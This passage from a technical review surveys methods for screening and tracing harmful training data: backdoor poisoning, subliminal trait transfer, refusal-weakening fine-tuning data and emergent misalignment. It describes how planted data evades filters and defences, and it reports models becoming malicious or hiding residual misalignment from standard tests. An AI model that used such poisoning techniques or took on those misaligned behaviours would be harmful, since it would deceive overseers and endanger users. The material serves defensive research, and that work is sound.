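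The extreme rarity of the planted documents would not by itself stop a screen from removing most of them. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set has about 260 million of them. A screen with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 2.6 million of these and catch about 238 of the 250 planted documents. A developer can accept losing 1% of a pretraining corpus, and the dozen planted documents left would be far fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. Even 60% recall would reduce the 250 to 100.

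Recognising the planted documents is the harder problem, because almost any phrase can serve as a trigger and the planted behaviour need not be on anyone's list of harms. A filter for low-quality text might catch documents that teach a model to write gibberish, but fluent documents would be harder to detect. An attacker who expects screening can also plant more documents.

The result is a limited guide to real attacks. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor introduced during pretraining survives realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

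### Tracing planted examples through activations

If someone sees a backdoor in action, the developer can try to trace it to the training data behind it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces a method for this called Representation Gradient Tracing, or RepT. RepT compares two examples by the model's activations on them and by the changes to those activations that would make each example's answer more likely. LESS instead compares the changes that the two examples would make to the model's parameters.

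For a prompt with its answer, $z$, the method takes two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. $H(z)_{\text{last}}$ is the activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the whole prompt but has not started to answer. $g(z)_{\text{first}}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer. It shows how those activations would have to change to make the given answer more likely. Joined end to end, the two lists form the example's *signature*,

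$$h(z)=\bigl[\,H(z)_{\text{last}}\,;\;g(z)_{\text{first}}\,\bigr],$$

and the score of a training example is the cosine between its signature and that of the bad answer:

$$s(z_{\text{train}},z_{\text{test}})=\cos\bigl(h(z_{\text{train}}),\,h(z_{\text{test}})\bigr).$$

To choose the layer, the researchers run a small set of examples through the model and compare the activations of neighbouring layers. They pick the point where the activations change most, reasoning that they are most specific to the task there. If no layer stands out, they use the last one, which usually works well.

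RepT is much faster than LESS when a developer has fine-tuned all of a model's parameters. For Llama 2 7B, scoring took 0.43 hours with RepT and 140 hours with LESS. When the model was fine-tuned with LoRA instead, the times were 0.37 and 0.56 hours.

Li and colleagues planted three kinds of data among examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. In one test, they added 250 harmful requests with compliant answers to 4,750 ordinary examples. In the backdoor test, they altered 250 of 5,000 examples to pair a trigger in the prompt with an insulting answer. In the third test, they included 100 factually wrong answers in a set of 1,000. One version replaced silver with sodium, and the other replaced Canada with Korea. A statement that Korea celebrates Thanksgiving in October contains nothing that a moderation classifier is built to flag.

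The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. AUPRC is the ranking score from the DABUF experiments, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but here the researchers computed it on only the top of each list.

| Planted data | Share of training set | Test prompts that produced the behaviour | AUPRC: LESS | AUPRC: best other earlier method | AUPRC: RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 100% | 0.591 | 0.332 | 1.000 |
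| Backdoor | 5% | 99.2% | 0.087 | 0.080 | 1.000 |
| Sodium for silver | 10% | 81.7% | 0.250 | 0.588 | 0.988 |
| Korea for Canada | 10% | 77.9% | 0.391 | 0.542 | 0.962 |

LESS did little better on the backdoor than a random ranking, which would score about 0.05. Li and colleagues attribute this to the close resemblance between clean and planted examples, since each planted one is an ordinary example with small changes. LESS also averages its gradient over the whole answer, so a short insult contributes little to it. RepT instead examines the point after the trigger has affected the model but before the harmless part of the answer has diluted the signal.

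### How hard the test was

RepT's scores are close to perfect, but its planted examples were unusually easy to find because they made up 5% to 10% of the training data, compared with 0.23% in the ToxicChat experiment. Measured in tokens, the 250 documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model were tens of thousands of times rarer than RepT's examples.

The planted examples also closely resemble one another. All the backdoored prompts contain the same trigger in the same position, and so do the prompts used to test the model. A developer who noticed that the failing prompts shared a word could have searched the training data for it. Li and colleagues compared RepT with six methods based on parameter gradients, but not with keyword search, which did well when Yu and colleagues planted invented facts.

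The harmful-answer test left out the refusals that caused trouble for tracing methods in Jiao and colleagues' benchmark. Refusals are a particular concern for RepT because half of its signature comes from the prompt alone. If a training set contains the same harmful request once with a compliant answer and once with a refusal, $H(z)_{\text{last}}$ is identical for both, so they can be distinguished only by the gradient.

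Whether the gradient can separate harmful answers from refusals depends partly on its length, because the signature joins the activation and gradient lists without rescaling them. Suppose, for illustration, that every activation list has length 10 and every gradient has length 1. If a harmful answer and a refusal of the same request have identical activations but exactly opposite gradients, their similarity score is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98. A compliant answer to a different harmful request, with activations at a cosine of 0.9 and an identical gradient, scores only (90 + 1)/101, or 0.90, so the refusal ranks higher. Li and colleagues found that the two lists together worked better than either alone, so the gradient does contribute, but a test with refusals would be needed to show whether it contributes enough.

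Li and colleagues did not retrain a model without the traced examples, and they leave repair to future work. The abstract of *Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes the method as identifying samples and phrases that "causally influence model behavior", but the score measures similarity. In these tests, the researchers knew the cause because they had planted it. The insults appeared in none of the test answers after clean training and in 99.2% after training with the planted set. RepT's top 250 contained all but about one of the 250 planted examples, so removing them would almost certainly have removed the backdoor. A retraining test would be more useful on data where nobody knows the cause, because the most similar examples there may not be responsible for the behavior.

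RepT can also score individual tokens. It adds up the gradients from all the tokens of the bad answer, after scaling each to length 1, and multiplies the sum by the scaled gradient of each token in a training answer:

$$s_j=\Bigl(\sum_i \hat g(z_{\text{test}})_i\Bigr)\cdot \hat g(z_{\text{train}})_j .$$

In one case, a model trained on the false facts answered a question about silver with "Na", the symbol for sodium. The highest-scoring tokens in the traced training examples were the same wrong symbol. A developer could then correct the symbol and keep the rest of the training example. Luo and colleagues' results with rewriting make this repair promising, but Li and colleagues show token scores only for an illustrative case and do not test a correction.

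The method would need changes before anyone could use it to search a pretraining corpus for 250 documents. A web page has no prompt and answer, so there is no obvious place to take the signature from. Li and colleagues also call scoring trillions of tokens a substantial engineering challenge. A developer who has never seen the trigger take effect has no bad answer to start from.

### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

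Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if nobody has planted harmful examples in the data. Earlier studies found that training on Alpaca data with no harmful content makes some models more likely to answer harmful requests. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* describes a method, LARF, for finding the examples that reduce safety the most. LARF uses the model the developer is about to fine-tune and needs no extra training.

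The first step is to find the layer with the most effect on refusals. The researchers use harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse by mistake, because small changes easily tip the model's decision on them. They strengthen one layer by multiplying its weights by $1+\alpha$ and count the refusals, $c^+$. They then weaken the same layer by multiplying its weights by $1-\alpha$ and count again, which gives $c^-$. The layer's sensitivity is

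$$k=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c^+(\alpha)-c^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

If a model refuses 70 prompts when a layer is strengthened by 10% and 40 when it is weakened by 10%, the 10% change gives a value of 30/0.1 = 300. The most sensitive layer was the 13th in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the 18th in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers did not use changes larger than 20% because they made many layers behave erratically.

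The second step compares each training example with two sets of references at that layer. Both contain the same harmful requests, with compliant answers in one set and refusals in the other. If $r(z)$ is the model's activations at the end of example $z$, and $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$ are the averages for the two sets, the score is

$$s(z)=\cos\bigl(r(z),r_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr)-\cos\bigl(r(z),r_{\text{safe}}\bigr).$$

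Both sets contain the same requests, so the subtraction should mostly cancel out their subject matter and leave something closer to the difference between complying and refusing. In LARF's tests, using only the unsafe references separated damaging examples from protective ones less well.

To check the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples at a time and measured how often they answered harmful requests. Llama 3.1 began with an attack success rate of 3.5% on the benchmark HarmBench. The rate rose to 18.5% after training on random Alpaca examples and to 39% after training on those with the highest LARF scores. Training on the lowest-scoring examples lowered it to 0%. With Dolly, another public instruction set, the rate rose to 51% with random examples and 85% with the highest-scoring ones.

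LARF selected the most damaging examples, or tied, in 16 of 18 comparisons with other methods. In the other two, both with Llama 3 and Dolly, GradSafe selected more damaging examples, even though it doesn't use the answers. LARF took half an hour on one GPU to score Alpaca, while a method that compares gradients took three hours on four GPUs.

The damaging examples tend to be long lists. In Llama 3.1's top 1,000 from Alpaca, 872 answers were point-by-point lists, compared with about 276 in an average 1,000. The answers were also about two and a half times as long as usual. The researchers suspect that because refusals are usually short, training on long, detailed answers makes a model less likely to refuse. However, longer answers also provide more text to learn from, and the random selections did not match them for length, so some of the extra damage may come from more training.

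For a developer, it is more useful to know how much removing such examples helps. The researchers took 10,000 examples each from datasets for coding, medical questions and mathematics, removed the 2,000 with the highest scores, and fine-tuned on the rest. For comparison, they removed 2,000 at random instead, averaging the results over three runs. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark for which an LLM judge gave the model's answer the worst possible harm rating.

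| Training data | Llama 3: random removal | Llama 3: LARF | Llama 3.1: random removal | Llama 3.1: LARF | Qwen2.5: random removal | Qwen2.5: LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 28.0 | 22.0 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| Medical questions | 29.3 | 28.8 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 25.8 | 20.5 |
| Mathematics | 18.8 | 18.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 26.3 | 25.5 |

Unlike most work on filtering fine-tuning data, this test retrains the model and includes a random control. The average rate falls from 22.8% to 20.1%. Removal lowered the rate by four to six points with the coding data, but by less than one point with mathematics, where the difference could be due to chance. Performance on the tasks hardly changed.

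Removing a fifth of the data therefore prevented only a small part of the harm. The remaining 8,000 examples probably have a weaker form of the same effect, since even random Alpaca examples made the models less safe. The researchers acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety and recommend combining it with safer fine-tuning methods.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

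In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from text that never mentions those preferences. They named the effect *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. They studied *distillation*, the common practice of training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic experiment with open-weight models. The researchers instructed the teacher to love a certain animal, using a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The teacher then continued sequences of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 valid examples. They fine-tuned the student on these examples without the instruction about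 the animal, then asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. A content screen would not have prevented this, because the training data contained only numbers.

Data other than numbers can also carry a trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found the effect with lists of names, colours and minerals, with reasoning about mathematics and common sense, and with summaries of news stories. They had used a list of rules and an LLM judge to remove references to the preferred animal. The strength of the effect varied a lot. With news summaries, a preference for whales was passed on almost every time, but a preference for giraffes was never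 passed on.

### Why the models need a common starting point

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. If the two models share a starting point, a single sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the student have parameters $\theta$ and the teacher $\theta+d$, where $d$ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. For some input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $Jd$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$. To see whether this change points towards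 the teacher, multiply it by $d$:

$$d^{\top}\bigl(\eta J^{\top}Jd\bigr)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\;\ge\;0.$$

The result is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The argument does not depend on what the input is about.

Suppose parameter $a$ affects both a model's favourite animal and its choice of numbers, while parameter $b$ affects only the numbers. The model's output on number sequences is $a+b$. The teacher's $a$ is 0.1 higher than the student's, and their $b$ is the same. To match the teacher's numbers, the student has to raise $a+b$ by 0.1, and gradient descent does this by raising each parameter by 0.05. The student has acquired half of the teacher's change in $a$ without training on any text about animals. If it had started from a different base model, its $a$ might not have affected its favourite animal, in which case the same training would not have passed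 on the preference.

The effect can be weak. If the same example had 99 parameters like $b$ instead of one, $a$ would rise by only 0.001. A student can move slightly towards the teacher without any visible change in its outputs, so the theorem does not guarantee that a trait will show.

Nief and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, whose *rank* controls how many parameters it adds. The wolf preference was strongest at rank 32. The student mentioned wolves in only 1% of answers at rank 2, less often than before training, and in 10.3% at rank 512, close to the starting level. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Changing the system prompt between training and testing also usually weakened or removed it. At rank 32, the share of answers mentioning wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they tested the student without a system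 prompt.

The paper's title calls subliminal learning a LoRA artifact, but this may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent effects in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works. LoRA is also a very common way to fine-tune models, so a problem limited to LoRA would still affect many developers. The sensitivity to the system prompt is perhaps more reassuring for now, although it also means a test with the wrong prompt could miss a trait.

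### Why tracing single examples may fail too

Tracing would start from a concrete failure, such as the student's unexpected answer about wolves. But few training examples would stand out in an influence ranking, because thousands of number sequences each contribute a small part of the student's preference. If a developer removed the 250 highest-ranked examples out of 10,000, the other 9,750 would still come from the same teacher, and the student would probably learn the preference almost as well. Removing 250 random examples might have much the same effect.

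The signal seems to be concentrated in certain tokens. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that it depends on the tokens where the teacher's prediction differs from an unbiased model's. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss eliminated the effect. But a developer needs the unbiased model to find these tokens, and has to know or suspect what the teacher's bias is.

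Tracing the data to the model that wrote it may be more practical. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether a teacher model passes its traits to a student model through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the teacher's preference. The paper concludes that filtering for related content is insufficient. It suggests recording where synthetic data comes from and testing the model that produced it, which a developer could do without identifying any bad examples.

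### Defences in 2026

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted data based on subliminal learning survived 11 data-level defences, including paraphrasing of every example. The data worked even when the teacher and student were different models, so the two may not need a common starting point when someone has designed the data to carry a trait.

Changing how the student trains can help more than filtering. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that removing explicit demonstrations of a trait did not significantly reduce its transfer. Two changes to training did reduce the transfer of animal preferences. One was to train on fewer examples and repeat each one more often. The other was *inoculation prompting*, which adds to the student's training prompts the instruction that gave the teacher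 its trait. Inoculation prompting requires the developer to know the trait.

Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE, a method for finding a trait that nobody has identified. The developer has the same teacher model generate a dataset for each of several tasks, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. The copies should learn different skills, but the teacher's trait should affect all of them in much the same way, so the method selects the parameter change that is most consistent across the copies.

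Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average change in the parameters and $S$ the matrix that describes how the changes vary from one dataset to another. The estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

Suppose three copies move by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a direction for some useful skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and about 10.7. Because the two movements are uncorrelated and the directions are at right angles, multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each average by its variance. This gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

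Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B with ten kinds of task. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the model's parameter change. This removed the animal preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. When they subtracted several times as much, the model became much worse at its task and began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A developer can use this to discover the hidden trait.

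STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so a person has to check what the direction does. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences, in one model and at one LoRA rank. All the teachers also expressed their preference unconditionally, and the researchers leave conditional traits, such as backdoors, to future work.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that conditional traits will be harder to deal with. Its detector almost perfectly identified traits carried by the part of a model that turns activations into words, and editing that part's weights could repair them. Conditional behaviours stored in the rest of the network remained a risk. To address it, the paper recommends tracking where data comes from and governing its use.

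## One measure used before and after training on emergent misalignment

In *emergent misalignment*, training on data with a narrow flaw makes a model behave worse far outside that area. This differs from subliminal learning, in which a trait spreads through training data with nothing visibly wrong in it. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it on code with security holes. Other researchers have since used directions in a model's activations to predict the effect before training, trace it afterwards and reverse it.

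### A narrow flaw with broad effects

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 6,000 requests for Python code. The users never asked for insecure code, but the assistant supplied it without warning. After training on these examples, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the harmful dataset's requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Because the second control had the same answers as the harmful dataset, screening only the answers could not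 have distinguished the two. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant might write insecure code for a lesson but would not give it to an unsuspecting user. However, when Dubiński and colleagues made the test questions resemble the teaching prompts, GPT-4.1 trained on the second control gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The model answers each one many times, and an LLM judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmful advice in three fields and collected 240 answers from each resulting model. The last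 column gives the highest rate of misaligned answers after training on good advice in the same fields.

| Model | Harmful medical advice | Harmful legal advice | Harmful security advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

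A rate of 0.4% is one answer in 240. The harmful advice was subtle, and the dataset creators had already removed everything that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous, so another pass with a moderation classifier would have done little to prevent the effect.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and several other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones. Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment in a reasoning model when the grader rewarded bad answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that even a model as large as Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, became less aligned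 after training on insecure code.

### Building a persona vector

To screen for emergent misalignment, a developer needs to measure how training data will change the model's character, because the text itself may contain only small errors. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Runjin Chen and colleagues, from Anthropic and several other institutions, introduced persona vectors in July 2025.

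*Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes how they built the vectors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the name and description of a trait and wrote pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also wrote 40 neutral questions, for example about how people should treat animals. The model under study answered each question ten times under each prompt. The researchers then averaged its activations over the answers that showed the trait, giving $\bar h^{+}$, and over the answers that did not, giving $\bar h^{-}$. The persona vector is the difference,

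$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}.$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common. Suppose a model has only two activations, and they average (5, 3) over the evil answers and (5, 1) over the helpful ones. The difference is (0, 2), so the first activation cancels out. It may be high in both sets just because all the answers are in English.

Adding the vector to a model's activations while it generates text strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it. This is evidence that the vector affects behaviour and is not just correlated with it.

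Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted persona vectors from Olmo 3 7B after 0.22% of its pretraining. The vectors' directions kept changing after that, but the early vectors still strengthened the same traits in the finished assistant. A developer can therefore measure a trait's direction before fine-tuning a model and expect it to represent much the same trait afterwards.

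### Scoring data before training

To predict the effect of a training example, the developer compares its answer with what the model would have written anyway. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the answer in the training data and $y'$ the model's own answer. If $a(x,y)$ is the average activation over an answer, the *projection difference* is

$$s(x,y)=v^{\top}\bigl[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\bigr].$$

If a training answer and the model's own answer both score 3 along the evil direction, the projection difference is 0, because training on that answer would teach the model nothing new about being evil. If another training answer scores only 2 but the model's own answer scores −1, the projection difference is 3. The second training answer is therefore more dangerous, even though its text looks milder.

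Runjin Chen and colleagues applied this score to eight fine-tuning datasets, using vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The higher a dataset scored for a trait, the more the model showed that trait after training on it. A developer can compute the score without a fine-tuned model, so this use of it is a form of screening.

They also scored real conversations from the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that the method found examples that promote the three traits even though they were not obviously problematic to people, or an LLM judge could not flag them. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* quotes the researchers' more careful wording, that such samples "may evade LLM-based detection".

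An LLM judge can miss damaging training data. Runjin Chen and colleagues found that training on invalid solutions to maths problems made models more evil. *Concept Influence* prints an example from a dataset of this kind. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the flawed solution doubles 48 instead of halving it, for a total of 144 instead of 72. A judge told to look for harmful content would find none in this solution. It would catch the mistake if told to check the arithmetic, but somebody would first have to suspect that bad arithmetic could make a model evil.

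Developers can also take the measurement during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a model's activations along seven trait directions during fine-tuning. Most of the movement was along one combination of the traits, and harmless datasets caused less of this movement in the two model families where the paper makes that comparison. A developer could use this measurement to stop a run early.

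### Influence on a trait instead of one answer

An ordinary influence function traces one bad answer back to the training data, but a long answer covers many things besides the trait of interest. In a test from *Concept Influence*, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon from the black market, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features to group the training data by topic, then added up the influence of each group. The ordinary influence function gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and even food.

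The method in *Concept Influence* asks instead which training examples strengthen the trait. It replaces the loss on the bad answer with the activation along a direction $v$, which can be a persona vector:

$$f_v(x)=v^{\top}a(x).$$

The influence of a training example $z$ on the trait is then

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Because of the minus sign, examples that strengthen the trait get high scores. The inverse Hessian and the training gradient are the same as in the ordinary influence function. The measure still uses a test text, $x_{\text{test}}$, but counts only the part of the model's activations along $v$. For the answer about revenge, the top groups were now about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the misaligned half of the training data.

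A few approximations turn this formula into the projection difference. The first is to ignore the Hessian. Next, let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how each parameter affects the activations on text $x$, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations on $z$. By the chain rule, the score becomes

$$-\,v^{\top}J_{\text{test}}J_z^{\top}g_z .$$

Also replacing the product $J_{\text{test}}J_z^{\top}$ with the identity matrix leaves only $-v^{\top}g_z$. Moving the activations in the direction $-g_z$ makes the training answer more likely. This is roughly the direction of the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the model's own answer, and substituting that difference for $-g_z$ gives the projection difference. Leaving out the model's own answer gives an even simpler score, the *Vector Filter* $v^{\top}a(x,y)$, which is an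 ordinary probe score.

Replacing the matrix product is the riskiest of these steps because it assumes that a parameter change that moves the activations on the training text will move them in the same way on the test text. This is reasonable if both texts are medical advice, but less so if one is a maths problem about clips and the other is a threat. The approximation may therefore be least reliable for emergent misalignment, where the training data and the bad behaviour can be very different. In the paper's retraining tests, the Vector Filter did sometimes fail on the maths data.

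The simple scores are much faster. On 1,000 training examples, the Vector Filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds and the full method 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The simple scores also need only the original model. The full method used the fine-tuned model and its most evil answers, so it can be applied only after fine-tuning has made the model misaligned. FAR.AI, the research group that led the work, recommends the gradient methods when the training data and the behaviour differ a lot, and the simple scores when they are similar.

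The Open Assistant experiment tested the scores on real fine-tuning data. Open Assistant is a public collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that volunteers wrote and rated, and about 2% to 3% of its content is toxic. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 base model on the English part. They chose Qwen2 over Qwen2.5 because Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well, which would have hidden any benefit from the data. They ranked the conversations by how much each seemed to contribute to the evil trait, then trained on only the safest.

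| Training data | Evil score (0 to 100) | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of the English data | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

Training on the safest 5% of the data gave the full gain in capability with about a sixth of the increase in the evil score. This is a useful result, but all the evil scores are very low, and some of the reduction may come from training on less data. The evil score rose with the amount of data, so a random 5% might also have scored below 2.3.

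### Repair without finding the guilty data

Wang and colleagues studied the same problem with features from a sparse autoencoder instead of vectors built for chosen traits. The autoencoder had learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. The researchers measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked 1,000 features with large increases. They then added each of these features' directions to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

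The most effective feature activates strongly on speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in their experiments.

These findings suggest an explanation for emergent misalignment. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, which can include a malicious character. That character also behaves badly in other situations, so the model does too.

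The toxic persona feature can also serve as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure or 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. The feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

Fine-tuning on secure code largely reversed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. After 35 steps of four examples each, or about 140 examples, only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, and that was one ambiguous case. After the same number of steps on correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. Neither repair required finding which of the 6,000 original examples had caused the misalignment, or retraining the model without them.

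After the repair, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suspect that unrelated good data mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour and leaves more of the original flaw in place. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 training steps.

Standard tests can also miss remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, after which the usual questions produced almost no misaligned answers. When they added an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, which resembles the original training data, the rate rose tenfold, though only to 0.41%. The usual questions missed much more misalignment when good data was mixed in from the start. Models trained on 20% insecure code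 and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on those questions, but 22.3% with the coding instruction. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 75% for insecure code may therefore be far too high for prompts that resemble the training data.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples removed misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This result comes from a different set-up and does not refute OpenAI's, but it is a reason to check that good examples work because of their content rather than their length.

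### Tracing a persona to web pages

Fine-tuning may strengthen a persona that the model learned in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues looked for the documents that taught it, using sparse autoencoder features in the four open-weight models. They first checked that the features affected behaviour. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after the most damaging fine-tuning. In the other three models, randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

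They then took one million web documents from the data for Olmo 3, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by the average activation of each of 23 features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse and sarcastic opinion pieces. Many came from blogs and fan sites. Few developers would list all of this as harmful, and a filter that removed it would also remove a lot of fiction and political argument.

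Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not make the models coherently misaligned. The researchers suspected that plain web pages were too unlike an assistant's training data, so they had language models clean up the documents and write a matching prompt for each. With these examples, Gemma 3 27B had the highest rate of misaligned answers, at 4.6%, and 32% of its answers were incoherent.

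They got a clearer effect when GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Gemma 3 27B then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random documents. Under 10% of the answers in the first case were incoherent. So the subject of the documents matters, but so does either the question-and-answer form or the style of machine-written text. They could not separate the effects of form and style in this experiment.

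Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their tracing shows only correlation. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so nobody knows whether the models ever trained on the documents at the top of the list. Even if they did, a high activation shows only that a document resembles the persona. A direct test would require pretraining models with and without such documents, which the researchers could not afford.

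Related experiments suggest that removing documents from pretraining may not help much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in what it said about AI, including one with filtered data. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and none was consistently more resistant. That work did not target stories about villains. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained small models on artificial tasks, which allowed complete control of the pretraining data. The share of misaligned examples in pretraining had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task, but it seemed to matter for a hard one.

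### Traits that nobody chose to measure

A developer can use a persona vector, like any other probe, for screening if they learn before training that the trait matters, or for tracing if they learn this afterward. Both uses require someone to name the trait first.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) show how a trait score can fail as a warning. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers that asserted one false fact about a recent event, and repeated this with 12 facts. For each fact, they generated one set of answers by instructing the model to assert the fact and never admit that it was false, and another by describing a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the two datasets differed only in how the answers read.

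The version from the direct instruction caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, and an LLM judge at most 1.2%. Persona vectors could distinguish false data from true, as the false datasets scored higher than matched true ones for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But they couldn't show which false version would cause more misalignment, because the two had similar scores on all eight traits measured.

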